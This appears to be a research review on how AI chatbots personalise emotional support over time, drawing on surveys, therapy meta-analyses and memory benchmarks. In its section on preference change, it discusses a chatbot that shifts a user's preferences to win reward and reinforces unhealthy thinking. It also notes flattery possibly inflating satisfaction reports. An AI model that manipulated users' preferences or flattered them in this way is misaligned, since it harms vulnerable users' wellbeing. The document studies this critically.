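# Personalised emotional support from AI: how systems adapt to a user over time, and how to tell whether it helps

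## What does it mean for an AI to adapt emotional support to one person?

An emotional support conversation is meant to ease a person's distress and help them cope, short of clinical treatment. People have these conversations with friends after a break-up or with colleagues after a bad meeting, and now also with chatbots that run on large language models. These models are programs that learn how to write replies from huge amounts of text. Personalisation means changing the support based on information the system has about the individual user, such as their temperament, what they said last week or what helped last time.

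A chatbot can give decent support without knowing any of that. It can ask what happened, show that it has understood and suggest something sensible, in much the same way for everyone. So the question about personalisation is whether adapting to the individual adds anything to competent support that every user gets alike.

*EmoHarbor* (Ye, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), which tests support systems on simulated users, gives an example of why adapting support to the person might matter. Two people have each just given a presentation that failed. One is a perfectionist who fixates on minor flaws, and the other is a resilient colleague frustrated that nobody offered constructive feedback. Both are told, "Don't be too hard on yourself." The perfectionist may feel that the remark belittles their sense of responsibility, while the colleague may take it as encouragement to accept the failure and grow.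 This illustrates the claim behind personalisation, that the same kind words can be good support for one person and poor support for another. Because the example is invented, it can't show how often such mismatches happen or how much they matter.

### How many people ask AI for emotional support

Estimates of how many people use chatbots for emotional support depend heavily on the wording of the question, and a narrow question gives the lowest figure. In Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026), a survey from February, 10% of US adults said they ever use chatbots for emotional support or advice, and 4% for companionship. Pew's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) shows that the share for support or advice falls steeply with age, from 20% of adults under 30 to 13% of those aged 30 to 49, 4% of those aged 50 to 64, and 2%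 of those 65 and older.

KFF (2026), a US health policy organisation, found at about the same time that 16% of people had used AI in the past year for mental health information or advice, which includes looking up symptoms. Only 9% had talked through their concerns with AI as they might with a companion, which is close to Pew's number. The Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) at Elon University used a broader definition in May that also counted role-play and casual chat, and found that 27% of American adults who use the internet met it.

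The AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* says that 33% of 2,028 participants in Britain used AI for emotional purposes at least once over a year, while 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. The weekly and daily figures matter more here because a system can only learn much about people who use it regularly.

More young people are turning to chatbots for emotional support. RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that 19.2% of Americans aged 12 to 21 had asked a chatbot for advice or help when they felt sad, angry, nervous or stressed, up from 13.1% a year earlier. Nearly two thirds of them had told nobody about it. People in distress also seem more likely to use these tools. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) describes a study in which nearly a third of adult users of generative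 AI, and almost half of those with severe psychological distress, used it for emotional support or other help with their mental health.

### ESConv and its three stages

Much of the research on building these systems goes back to ESConv, a dataset from *Towards Emotional Support Dialog Systems* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2021). Crowdworkers chatted in pairs, where one person brought a real problem, current in three quarters of cases, and the other tried to help. Liu and colleagues modelled the task on the support that peers, friends and family give, not on professional counselling. They counted a conversation as effective if the help-seeker's distress, rated from 1 to 5, was lower at the end.

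The supporters learned a sequence of three stages. In exploration, the supporter finds out what the problem is. In comforting, they show empathy and understanding. In action, they offer information or suggestions that might help the person cope. Liu and colleagues adapted this sequence from the psychologist Clara Hill, whose middle stage is insight, in which the helper leads the person to a new understanding of themselves. They replaced insight with comforting because reinterpreting somebody's feelings and behaviour is difficult, and risky for a supporter without much experience.

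With the failed presentation, exploration would mean asking what went wrong and what the speaker makes of it, and action might mean suggesting that they ask a manager for detailed comments. "Don't be too hard on yourself" belongs to comforting, and would fall under "affirmation and reassurance", one of eight labels that supporters attached to their messages. Other labels include questions, reflection of feelings, self-disclosure and providing suggestions. The stages have a default order, which supporters can change to suit the conversation, according to *Before and After ChatGPT* (2026), a review of the field. In ESConv, supporters mostly asked questions early and made suggestions later, while comforting messages made up a fairly steady share throughout.

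Of 5,449 people who applied to be supporters, 425 passed the training, and Liu and colleagues kept 1,053 of 2,472 conversations. (*Improving Multi-turn Emotional Support Dialogue Generation with Lookahead Strategy Planning* (2022) counts 1,300 dialogues in the larger version that later researchers use.) The conversations they kept lasted about 23 minutes on average, and average distress in them fell from 4.04 to 2.14. This fall doesn't measure how well this kind of support works, because a drop of at least one point was among the main criteria for keeping a conversation, and there was no comparison group.

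The team also trained a small chatbot, BlenderBot, on the data and had people talk to different versions of it. The trained version won 73 of 100 comparisons against the untrained one and lost 20. A second comparison used two versions with the same training, one that chose its type of reply to fit the conversation and one that chose at random. The first won 56 to 36. Neither version had any information about the person beyond what that person had just typed. Fitting the type of reply to the conversation therefore improves support even without personalisation, so personalisation has to improve on support that already does this.

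ESConv is still a reference point. *Right Destination, Wrong Journey* (2026) compares synthetic dialogues with it as the public sample of real human support, but cautions that its supporters were trained crowdworkers, not counsellors, and that the conversations are short. ESConv is also limited for studying personalisation, because the supporter knows nothing about the help-seeker's state beforehand and whatever they learn is of no use afterwards.

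### What the system adapts to

Adaptation can run on very different timescales, and people who say "personalised" don't always mean the same one.

The simplest form of adaptation uses a fixed profile, which is a stored summary of a user's traits, circumstances and preferences. The profiles that Ye and colleagues wrote for their simulated users cover age, occupation, personality, habits, the current problem and what the person hopes to get out of talking. A system with the perfectionist's profile could skip the reassurance and ask which part of the talk bothers them most. But a profile describes how someone usually is, and even a perfectionist sometimes just wants reassurance.

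Adaptation within one conversation means responding as the user's needs change. Ye and colleagues' simulated users update their view of the situation, their feelings and what they want from the conversation after every reply. The perfectionist might arrive ashamed, calm down after ten minutes and then want a plan for next time. A system can follow this shift without any stored information. This kind of adaptation is also hard to separate from ordinary competence, since any good listener does it, and the BlenderBot version with the better timing did a crude form of it. A study that counts the benefits of paying attention as benefits of personalisation will therefore overstate how much knowing the individual adds.

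The third kind works across conversations and depends on cross-session memory, meaning information from earlier conversations that the system can use in later ones. *ES-MemEval* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 18 invented users, who average 22 conversations each over about 15 months. One user feels overwhelmed by her sister's engagement, which only makes sense to someone who remembers her own break-up from a different conversation. People mention facts like these over months, seldom explain how they connect, and change in the meantime. The system therefore has to infer a person's traits, preferences and state, and keep revising those inferences, which Chen and colleagues call user modelling.

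In their results, a model's access to the user's history strongly affected how personal its replies were, but had much less effect on how supportive they were, because general strategies often sufficed. The users were invented, so these results are weak evidence of how real people would fare, but they do suggest that a system can come across as supportive while knowing almost nothing about the person.

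### The adaptation loop

Systems that adapt over time mostly repeat the same cycle. They observe the user, store something, choose a response, receive feedback and update what they have stored. PAIR, a companion that 19 people used for 14 days in a field study by Quan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support*, is a working case:

1. The user checks in after something has happened and describes it by voice or text. PAIR estimates how they feel.
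2. It draws on what it has stored about them, including earlier conversations and corrections the user has made. (Designs for this memory vary a lot.)
3. It picks a strategy according to how intense the emotion is, how much control the user has over the situation and when the event takes place, and then guides a short conversation.
4. The user reports how they feel before and after, and gives feedback on the guidance.
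5. PAIR adds the corrections and outcomes to its memory, for use at the next check-in.

In theory, if reassurance doesn't help the perfectionist after one bad presentation, the system records that and asks about specifics after the next one. But PAIR sometimes lost corrections that users had made, and some of its advice was repetitive.

I would expect the feedback step to cause the most trouble in any such design, except that developers can at least see it fail when users complain.

 

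Failures are harder to catch when the user doesn't complain. A user may thank the system out of politeness, or rate a chat highly straight afterwards because they liked it, and still be no better off a week later.

### What users want and what helps them

A support preference is the kind of support a user says or shows they want, such as listening, reassurance or advice. A support need is the kind that would leave them better off. The two often coincide, and people usually know something about what helps them. But the frustrated colleague may enjoy hearing "Don't be too hard on yourself" and still go into the next presentation without the feedback they lacked before. The perfectionist may ask for a list of every mistake and feel worse after reading it. Liu and colleagues similarly argue that comfort may not improve a person's mood much if nothing in the conversation prompts them to act.

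Satisfaction figures therefore need careful reading. In the RAND survey, 92% of the young people who had asked chatbots for advice called it somewhat or very helpful, but the researchers warn that this may reflect the chatbots' tendency to flatter. Pew Research Center (2026) found in June that the American public more often says chatbots hurt than help people who use them for loneliness, depression or stress, though neither survey measured whether users got better.

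Preference change is any shift over time in what a user wants, whatever the cause. As Quan and colleagues note, a recurring worry may call for reassurance at first and practical help later, and a system that adapts should adjust its support accordingly. Induced preference change is a shift caused by the AI's behaviour. Suppose the perfectionist gets nothing but reassurance for months and comes to want nothing else. The system's records would show it meeting the user's preferences better and better, just as they would if it had adapted successfully.

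Training can cause this problem. Developers often train a chatbot using a reward model, a second model that scores the chatbot's responses. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) imagine a therapy chatbot whose reward model captures the initial preferences of a user, Charlie. If Charlie starts out endorsing unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot may keep encouraging them, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. Scoring the chatbot on his later satisfaction doesn't solve this, because it rewards the chatbot for making him easier to satisfy.

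Evaluation has a similar weakness, because many studies rely on an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's responses. Ye and colleagues point out that a judge given only the transcript might rate "Don't be too hard on yourself" high for empathy, while the perfectionist would rate it low.

Studies with real people usually report an effect size, d, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individuals' scores spread. If wellbeing scores have a standard deviation of 10 points and one group averages 2 points more than the other, d is 0.2, which researchers conventionally call small. The meaning of d depends on the comparison group. Comparing users of a personalised chatbot with people who got no support shows whether the chatbot helped. To measure what personalisation added, researchers must compare those users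 with people who got equally competent support that wasn't tailored to them.

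## How much does tailoring help when people give the support?

Most of the good evidence on tailoring comes from therapy, where it tends to improve symptoms by 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations more than competent standard treatment does. Researchers have done fewer and smaller studies of everyday support between friends and partners, mostly to find out which kind of support works rather than whether it should differ from person to person.

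### Matching support to the problem

The best-known theory here is optimal matching, the idea that support helps when its type fits the problem. The psychologist Carolyn Cutrona proposed it in 1990 and developed it with Daniel Russell. According to the US National Cancer Institute's *Social Support*, support protects people from stress by changing how they see a situation or cope with it, and in theory it can do this only as far as it meets the situation's demands.

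Cutrona and Russell put most weight on how much control a person has over the situation. Someone who can still change it should gain most from advice and information, which help them act, while someone who can't, for instance after a death, should gain most from comfort. The companion PAIR uses a similar idea to pick a strategy.

The theory has held up only partly. In one test, sixty married people told their spouse about something stressful, and observers rated how much control the person had over it. Spouses gave information most often when control was high, as the theory predicts. But of the five types of support the researchers recorded, only information got different ratings depending on control. Ratings of the support also don't show whether anyone coped better afterwards.

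Even if optimal matching theory were fully confirmed, that would be little evidence about whether user profiles help. The theory is about fitting support to the problem, which a listener can usually learn about by asking. The perfectionist and the frustrated colleague whose presentations failed have about the same control over their next one, so under the theory both should get much the same support.

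### Comfort and reframing

Some experiments also measure recovery. Nils and Rimé (2012), in *Beyond the Myth of Venting*, recruited 89 pairs of people who were close to each other, mostly friends. One member of each pair watched a short film about child prostitution, cruelty to animals and Nazi concentration camps. The other, a psychology student who hadn't seen it, then talked with them about it for five to ten minutes, following one of four sets of instructions. Some listeners showed empathy, some offered a more hopeful way of seeing the film (reframing), some did both and some did neither. The reframers pointed out, for example, that such pictures had helped change laws on sex tourism, and that people also develop vaccines and help the homeless. Two days later, the viewers watched the film again.

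Right after the conversation, participants whose listener had reframed the film rated their upset at 6.17 out of 10 on average, compared with 7.10 for those whose listener had not. Participants who received empathy reported being more upset than those who didn't (7.01 compared with 6.23). After the second viewing, the reframing groups averaged 5.70 and the others 7.08 (d of about 0.6), and empathy no longer made a clear difference. Empathy made people feel closer to their listener and less lonely, but only on the first day.

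Nils and Rimé didn't ask their participants what they wanted, so we can't tell whether they preferred comfort to reframing. Earlier research that Nils and Rimé cite does indicate that people mostly share bad experiences to get support, validation and comfort, although *Intrapersonal, interpersonal and social outcomes of the social sharing of emotion*, a review of this field, also lists advice and clarification among their motives. The closest measure in the study is how much participants said, two days later, that the conversation had helped. Those who got empathy rated it somewhat higher (4.51 against 3.96 out of 7), but the gap could be chance. Reframing made no detectable difference to that rating, even though it was what had reduced people's distress. So people may not notice which part of a conversation helped them.

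An experiment by Lepore and colleagues from 2004, which Nils and Rimé describe, points the same way. After an upsetting film, participants talked to someone who challenged their view of it, talked to someone who validated it, talked alone or didn't talk. Only those whose view had been open to challenge recovered better than the people who stayed silent. (Two earlier film experiments did find some benefit from simply talking, so the evidence isn't uniform.)

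I would be cautious about the size of the reframing effect. It is easier to reinterpret a film about strangers than one's own divorce, and the reframers had real good news to pass on. They also followed a script that included calling the participant's feelings normal and legitimate, so even the detached reframers offered some validation.

For personalisation, it matters more that empathy and reframing didn't seem to interfere with each other. With about 22 pairs per condition, the study could have missed a conflict between them, but its results suggest that a listener could offer both to everybody. The stage closest to reframing is insight, which ESConv's designers left out because they thought it risky. Restoring some of it might help users more than learning which of them like to be comforted, and wouldn't require the system to remember anything about them.

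### Giving clients the treatment they prefer

Therapy research has tested tailoring on many more people. *The impact of accommodating client preference in psychotherapy* (Swift, Callahan and colleagues, 2018) is a meta-analysis that pooled results from 53 studies with more than 16,000 clients. Clients who got what they preferred had better outcomes (d = 0.28) than clients who got something else, and the odds of dropping out were 1.79 times as high in the second group.

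That comparison can make honouring preferences look better than it is, because someone who asked for talking therapy and got pills may do badly out of disappointment. Some trials also let people who refuse random assignment pick their own treatment, so the groups may differ from the start. The cleanest design isolates the effect of being able to choose by first randomising people to have a choice or no choice, then randomising those without a choice to one of the treatments.

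Johnson, Radunz and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of patient choice on uptake, adherence, and outcomes*, left out trials in which people could refuse randomisation and found an effect of choice on depression of d = 0.17, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true effects that fit the data) from 0.08 to 0.27. But only three of the seven depression trials with the cleanest design found a benefit. Eigenhuis, van Buuren and colleagues (2024), in *The Effects of Patient Preference on Clinical Outcome, Satisfaction and Adherence*, pooled 26 randomised trials on anxiety and depression and found no clear effect on symptoms (d = 0.06, interval −0.03 to 0.15). A true effect of about 0.1 would fit both intervals.

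Most of these trials offered a choice between medication and psychotherapy, or between two psychotherapies. Wanting a chatbot to listen instead of giving advice is a very different kind of preference. *Activity Preferences in Psychotherapy* is more relevant because it deals with what clients want to do in sessions. It gives no evidence that clients did better when the style their clinician had trained in matched those preferences, though training is only a rough guide to what a clinician does with clients.

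### Telling therapists how the client is doing

Progress feedback is the closest thing in therapy to the adaptation loop. Clients regularly fill in a standard questionnaire, often every session, and the therapist sees the scores and can adjust the treatment. In trials, therapists in the comparison group don't see scores, so the difference in outcomes shows what the feedback adds, provided therapists use it.

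Therapists seem to need feedback on their patients' progress. *Using Progress Feedback to Enhance Treatment Outcomes* (de Jong, Douglas and colleagues, 2024) describes a study in which clinicians expected 3 of 550 patients to get worse, and 40 did. Yet the gain from feedback is small. *Using progress feedback to improve outcomes and reduce drop-out, treatment duration* (de Jong, Conijn and colleagues, 2021) pooled 58 studies with 21,699 patients and found an effect of d = 0.15 on symptoms. Dropout was 20.9% with feedback and 24.5% without. Slightly fewer patients got worse with feedback (4.6% against 5.4%), but that difference may be due to chance.

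Some of the 0.15 may come from the questionnaire. The effect was 0.19 when researchers measured the outcome with the same questionnaire that therapists were monitoring, and 0.08 when they used a separate one. Clients who answer the same questions every week, and know their therapist reads the answers, may start to answer differently without feeling much better.

What therapists could do with the scores also mattered. Among clients who weren't progressing as expected, raw scores alone had almost no effect (d = 0.04). When therapists also had tools to help them find out what was going wrong, such as poor motivation or a weak relationship with the client, the effect was 0.36. A chatbot that asks "did this help?" after every conversation gets a raw score but no information about what went wrong.

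### Tailored against standard therapy

Nye, Delgadillo and Barkham (2023), in *Efficacy of personalized psychological interventions*, come closest to testing whether personalisation adds anything to competent support. They pooled nine randomised trials (5,134 patients) comparing personalised with standard therapy, and found an advantage for personalised therapy of d = 0.22 (interval 0.05 to 0.39). Without the two trials at high risk of bias, the advantage was 0.14 (0.08 to 0.20). They estimate that at this smaller size, about 13 people would need personalised therapy for one more to do better.

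In the same review, personalised therapy had an effect of 0.89 compared with waiting lists, support groups and weekly check-ins, but most of that comes from getting therapy at all.

"Personalised" covers several things in these trials. Some used an assessment to decide how intensive a patient's treatment should be, with an effect of d = 0.14. In others, therapists or programs built a treatment from parts that suited the individual, such as modules for their symptoms. The effect there was larger, at 0.37, but it comes from only four trials whose results varied widely, and the interval runs from 0.01 to 0.74. Patients also often knew that their treatment was the personalised one, which may have made them more hopeful and improved their scores.

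People differ in what helps them, but the differences may be modest overall, which could be why tailoring doesn't help more. *The efficacy of personalized psychological interventions in adolescents* (Li, Gleeson and colleagues, 2024) describes a study in which 27% of participants benefited from doing things that had worked for them in the past, while 14% had worse mental health when they did so. But Nye and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of depression trials in which outcomes varied only 9% more among people who got therapy than among those who didn't.

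If the benefit someone gets from therapy is unrelated to how they would have done without it, a 9% higher variance implies that the benefit has a standard deviation of about 0.3 (the square root of 0.09). This allows a rough estimate of how much tailoring could help. If two therapies are equally good on average, and their benefits for any one person are unrelated and follow a bell curve, always picking the better one for each person would beat picking at random by about 0.17 standard deviations. The assumptions are crude. More options would raise the figure, but wrong choices, which any real therapist or algorithm will sometimes make, would lower it.

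### Symptoms, satisfaction and staying in treatment

The table lists the estimates, with 95% intervals in brackets. An odds ratio above 1 means people with tailored treatment were more likely to stay in it or keep to it.

| Kind of tailoring | Symptoms (d) | Staying in treatment (odds ratio) |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences, anxiety and depression (Eigenhuis and colleagues) | 0.06 (−0.03 to 0.15) | 1.55 (1.28 to 1.87) |
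| Preferences, symptoms for depression only (Johnson and colleagues) | 0.17 (0.08 to 0.27) | 1.46 (1.17 to 1.83) |
| Progress feedback (de Jong and colleagues) | 0.15 (0.10 to 0.20) | 1.19 (1.03 to 1.38) |
| Personalised therapy, without high-bias trials (Nye and colleagues) | 0.14 (0.08 to 0.20) | not pooled |

Honouring people's preferences does more to keep them in treatment than to relieve their symptoms. It may also make them more satisfied. Eigenhuis and colleagues found an effect of 0.33 on satisfaction, over five times their estimate for symptoms, though from only six studies and with an interval from 0.08 to 0.59. Feedback and personalised therapy, which respond to how the client is doing or what they're suffering from, have more consistent effects on symptoms. Few trials followed people up for long, so we don't know how long these effects last.

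### From therapy to software

Tailoring will probably help less when the support comes from a chatbot. Chatbot users are often not ill, so they have less room to improve, and the personalised therapies in Nye and colleagues' review had no clear effect on general distress (d = 0.09, interval −0.01 to 0.20). Better retention is also less valuable. A client who stays in therapy gets more of a treatment that works and eventually finishes it, whereas a chatbot has no last session, and someone who keeps coming back may be getting better or may just like using it.

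The baseline is harder to carry over to chatbots. *Routine Outcome Monitoring and Clinical Feedback in Psychotherapy* points out that therapists have always adjusted general plans to each patient. The trials therefore measure what formal tailoring adds when the therapist already adapts, and the total value of adapting could be much larger. A chatbot that gave everyone the same script would have more to gain from tailoring. But current chatbots already respond to what a user tells them, so their baseline is closer to the therapist's.

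Research on internet-based treatment is more relevant here. According to *A systematic review on personalization of treatment components in IBIs*, individual support from a human seems to give slightly better results than standardised automated support. In depression, human guidance didn't generally improve outcomes, but patients with more severe symptoms may benefit from it. The comparison between individual and standardised support doesn't isolate the effect of tailoring, because the individual support also came from a person.

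Software does have the advantage that it can use feedback every time. In a trial that de Jong and colleagues describe, only half of the therapists actively used the feedback they received, and it helped only those therapists' patients. Trials of the systems themselves would have to show whether this advantage makes up for software's disadvantages. Until they do, a gain of 0.1 to 0.2 over a good untailored chatbot seems a reasonable guess, though zero wouldn't be surprising.

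## How does a system learn and remember what a user needs?

A chatbot can learn about a user in four ways. The user can describe themselves in advance, answer a question, correct a mistake, or mention something from which the system draws a conclusion. All four mostly reveal support preferences, since people can say what they want more easily than what would help them. The system then has to store what it learned in a form it can still use months later, and stop relying on it once it is no longer true.

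### What users write about themselves

The simplest way for a system to learn what a user needs is to let the user state it on a settings page. ChatGPT does this with custom instructions, which OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* describes as direct guidance from the user about what the chatbot should know and how it should respond.

In *Customizing Emotional Support*, Zheng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built ChatLab, a website where people set up their own support chatbot by filling in text boxes about themselves and the character it should play. Twenty-two adults in mainland China, all at least moderately lonely, used it for seven to ten days and created 118 characters. One student had the chatbot play her PhD supervisor when she was worried about her work, and a cute little daughter when she was lonely. Others had it play a pet dog, an ex-partner or the philosopher Heidegger.

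Most participants made several characters, so what one person wanted could change within days, and a single profile would not have captured that. But the researchers asked participants to customise a chatbot every day and encouraged them to be creative, so people would probably make fewer characters without those instructions.

Written descriptions also had limits. Participants felt that a few lines couldn't convey their situation, but they found longer descriptions a chore. Some wanted a button for their current mood because they would otherwise forget to mention it. Some descriptions were also fictional. A woman from a family that favoured sons described herself as the spoiled son, to see what a mother's unconditional love would be like. A system that stored this as fact would have been badly wrong about her.

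Zheng and colleagues didn't try to measure whether customising a chatbot made anyone feel better.

### Questions, corrections and inferences

A system can ask what a user needs today with a question such as "do you want ideas, or do you just want to talk?", which takes seconds to answer. But the system has to detect when it needs to ask, and someone in distress may have little patience for questions. Corrections such as "please stop giving me tips" are even clearer, but they come only after the system has made a mistake, and only from users who are willing to complain.

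Inference takes no effort from the user, but it can be wrong without the user noticing. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a study of ChatGPT's memory, gives the example of a user who asked for bands like Nirvana, after which ChatGPT stored that the user likes Nirvana. That's probably true, and harmless if it isn't. Similar inferences are riskier in emotional support. If someone once asks how to stop crying at work, a system could infer that they want tips every time they are upset, which they never said.

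### Three ways to keep the information

The system can put the user's full history, meaning every earlier conversation, into the model's input each time. This leaves nothing out, but models get worse at using their input as it gets longer. Chen and colleagues tested models on simulated users with histories of 11,000 to 19,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). A small model, Mistral-8B, scored 0.42 out of 2 on questions about the user when its input limit was 20,000 tokens, and 0.56 when the limit was 2,000. A larger model, Mistral-24B, handled long inputs much better, but real histories can be much longer than the simulated ones.

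A system can keep a **rolling summary**, a short account of the user that it rewrites after each conversation, as the companion PAIR does. The summary stays short however long the person keeps talking, but it leaves out whatever seemed unimportant at the time, and often dates and circumstances too. For example, it might say "prefers practical advice" when the person only wanted practical advice about one particular problem. If the original conversation hasn't been kept, nobody can check the summary against it.

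A system can store its conversations and retrieve the passages most similar to the user's new message. This keeps the original wording but misses relevant passages that don't resemble the message. In Chen and colleagues' example, a user feels overwhelmed by her sister's engagement, and the relevant memory is her own break-up, which a similarity search could miss. Retrieving whole conversations worked better than retrieving single messages (1.27 against 1.15 out of 2 for Mistral-24B), presumably because a message often makes little sense alone. Even so, the four conversations the search returned contained only 65% of the relevant evidence.

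### How ChatGPT and Claude remember

Commercial products mix these designs. According to *Dreaming*, OpenAI's June 2026 announcement, ChatGPT's memory began in April 2024 as a list of short notes, which often became outdated. A year later OpenAI added a background process, which it calls dreaming, that reviews past chats and selects what to keep. The June version uses a much stronger form of this process and revises memories over time. For example, a note that the user is going to Singapore in July later becomes a note that they went.

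A trip has an end date, which makes it an easy case. There is no date on which somebody stops wanting advice.

ChatGPT can also draw on files and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on the user's plan and region. Users can read and correct a summary of what it remembers, but OpenAI says it leaves some things out. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* reports that in the company's own tests, between 2025 and 2026, recall of facts rose from 67.9% to 82.8%, following of preferences from 55.3% to 71.3%, and accuracy over time from 52.2% to 75.1%. OpenAI's examples of these abilities involve camera equipment, vegetarian meals and travel, so the scores may not carry over to emotional support.

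Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, remembers context from earlier conversations, and users on paid plans can also have it search those conversations, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. Memory is on by default, but Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* describes a separate setting for sensitive topics and a notice each time Claude saves something about one.

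### What ChatGPT stored about 80 people

Dash and colleagues studied what ChatGPT had stored about its users. Eighty regular users, mostly in Europe and the United States, requested their data under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and donated it. Sixty-five had stored memories, 2,050 in total. These memories come from the older list of notes, so the newer system may well behave differently.

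Users had asked for only 84 of the memories, or 4%. ChatGPT had created the rest without being asked. The researchers identified requests by searching for words such as "remember" and "store", so they will have missed a few with unusual phrasing, but hardly enough to change the result.

About half of the memories (52%) contained psychological information. A language model labelled them, and its labels matched those of human annotators 93% of the time on a sample. Of the psychological memories, 73% recorded desires, a broad category that includes preferences, wishes and goals. Only 14% recorded emotions, such as one user feeling lonely at times despite having friends and family.

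ChatGPT's notes therefore held far more about what people wanted than about how they felt. That is sensible for a list meant to last, since moods pass. But a preference can stay on the list after the mood that produced it has passed, with no note to explain why the person had it.

The study also found personal data, as the GDPR defines it, in 28% of memories. The memories included health information about 35% of participants, although OpenAI's policy was not to store sensitive information unless users asked.

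Most of the memories were probably accurate when ChatGPT wrote them. Dash and colleagues had a language model compare each memory with the user's history. It rated 77% as stated or paraphrased, 14% as logical inferences, and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. Some of the 9% may be accurate, because the information came from uploaded files that the model couldn't see. The paper also reports that 84% of memories were directly grounded in what users had written. This is weaker evidence, because it is based on the share of a memory's words that also appear somewhere in the user's history, and a false memory could easily use the same words.

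### ES-MemEval: can models use what they remember?

A correct record only helps if the model can reason with it. ES-MemEval, the benchmark by Chen and colleagues, tests this with a dataset called EvoEmo. They built each of its 18 virtual users from several short ESConv conversations by different people, added a profile and a timeline of life events, and had the model GPT-4o write further conversations to fit. Human annotators checked the results. There are 401 sessions and 1,209 questions, which cover five abilities:

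- Information extraction means finding facts in the history.
- Temporal reasoning means working out what happened when, and what led to what.
- Conflict detection means noticing that two things the user said don't agree, and settling which one holds now.
- Abstention means declining to answer when the history doesn't contain the answer.
- User modelling means keeping an up-to-date picture of the person.

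GPT-4o graded the answers from 0 to 2. The table shows the average scores of two models, with and without retrieval of the four most relevant sessions.

| Ability | Mistral-24B | Mistral-24B with retrieval | GPT-4o | GPT-4o with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information extraction | 1.03 | 1.42 | 1.22 | 1.46 |
| Temporal reasoning | 0.84 | 1.04 | 1.13 | 1.20 |
| Conflict detection | 0.96 | 1.32 | 1.00 | 1.46 |
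| Abstention | 1.20 | 1.43 | 1.67 | 1.30 |
| User modelling | 0.96 | 1.07 | 1.13 | 1.19 |
| All questions | 1.01 | 1.27 | 1.25 | 1.33 |

Retrieval helped a lot with facts and contradictions, but did little for user modelling, the ability personalisation needs most. Given four old conversations, GPT-4o also got worse at abstaining, and more often answered questions that couldn't be answered from the history. In a support conversation, it could remind someone of an experience they never had.

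These models are old now, and newer ones would surely score higher overall.

Chen and colleagues also ran whole support conversations in 34 scenarios, with GPT-4o playing the user and then rating the chatbot from 1 to 5. Across the five models, access to the full history raised the average rating for personalisation by 1.3 points and for emotional support by 1.5. When GPT-4o was also the chatbot, personalisation rose from 3.32 to 5.00 and emotional support from 2.79 to 5.00. These ratings don't support their conclusion that memory matters much less for emotional support than for personalisation.

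The benchmark gives no good reason to think that a system can be just as supportive while knowing little about the user. Taken at face value, its results suggest the opposite, but they are weak evidence because GPT-4o was rating conversations with itself and gave itself full marks for everything, including memory. By a separate measure, its replies with the full history reflected only 35% of the relevant observations about the user, up from 23% with no history. A good reply needn't mention everything, but any visible use of the past seems to have been enough for full marks.

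### Advice in March, listening in June

Suppose a user's manager criticises her work in March. She tells her chatbot to skip the sympathy and help her plan a response, and the chatbot records that she prefers practical advice. In May her father dies. In June she writes that she cried at her desk after another bad meeting. This time she only wants someone to listen, but doesn't say so.

The full history contains everything a careful reader would need, but the only explicit statement about how to support her dates from March. A rolling summary may have kept the preference and dropped the reason for it. Retrieval selects passages that resemble the new message, so it will find the March conversation about the manager but may well miss the one about her father. All three designs could easily produce the same reply, a plan for the next meeting.

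*HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can keep track of a user's preferences as they change. It uses about six months of generated conversation for each of 360 simulated users. Sometimes a life event changes what a user wants, and the user mentions the event without stating the new preference. The model then has to pick the best of five replies. When a preference has changed, one of the wrong replies usually fits the old preference.

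The best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, answered 52.8% of the questions correctly. Ten scored below the 20% expected from guessing. This was possible because the researchers kept only questions that five models had answered wrongly without the history. All 25 models were less accurate on preferences that had changed than on those that had not.

The difference was small, though, averaging 2.7 percentage points. When models were wrong about a changed preference, they chose the outdated reply 29.2% of the time, compared with 25% if their errors had been spread evenly. Most of the difficulty, then, was in working out any preference from such a long history. The failure to update was clearer when the histories were shorter and the preference had come up within the previous two weeks. In those cases, the gap was 5.7 points, and the outdated reply made up 47.7% of the errors.

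When a standard keyword search replaced the full history, Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on changed preferences fell from 52.1% to 42.2%. The search found the conversation about the life event in 18.5% of cases, slightly less often than picking passages at random would have. A message about a funeral, for example, contains nothing about how the user likes to be comforted, so a search for that preference can miss it.

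Li and colleagues then gave two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, only the relevant conversations for 200 questions. The models scored 27% and 58%, no better than when they were given all the conversations. Adding one sentence in which the user stated the changed preference raised those scores by 22 and 11 percentage points. Scores fell when the models were told to write notes first and record any changed preferences.

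People find these inferences easier. When annotators saw the old preference and the conversation about the event, the majority picked the intended new preference in 87% of 60 cases.

But real life events may not change preferences very often. To decide how often events should change preferences in their simulation, the researchers followed 160 people for 13 weeks and asked about their preferences before and after something each person had planned to do. After 17.5% of these events, between two and five of six related preferences had moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. Some of that movement may only reflect inconsistent answers. The events were also planned, and the preferences concerned things like food, risk and planning, so the figure is weak evidence about how bereavement changes the comfort someone wants. Still, a system that assumed every life event had changed what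 the user wants would often be wrong, so it makes more sense for it to ask.

### Asking when a preference is in doubt

People seem to prefer that a system act on a preference only when it is established. In *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty*, Dey, Das and colleagues (2026) showed annotators 500 dialogues in which a preference was established, uncertain or revised, and asked them to choose between replies. When the preference was established, annotators chose a reply that simply acted on it 90.4% of the time. When it was uncertain, they did so only 8.5% of the time. Most of their other choices were split almost evenly between checking whether the preference still held, asking for missing information, and offering options without committing to one.

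The eight models tested behaved differently. Acting on the stored preference was the main strategy in 59% of their replies when the preference was uncertain, and in 52% when the user had revised it.

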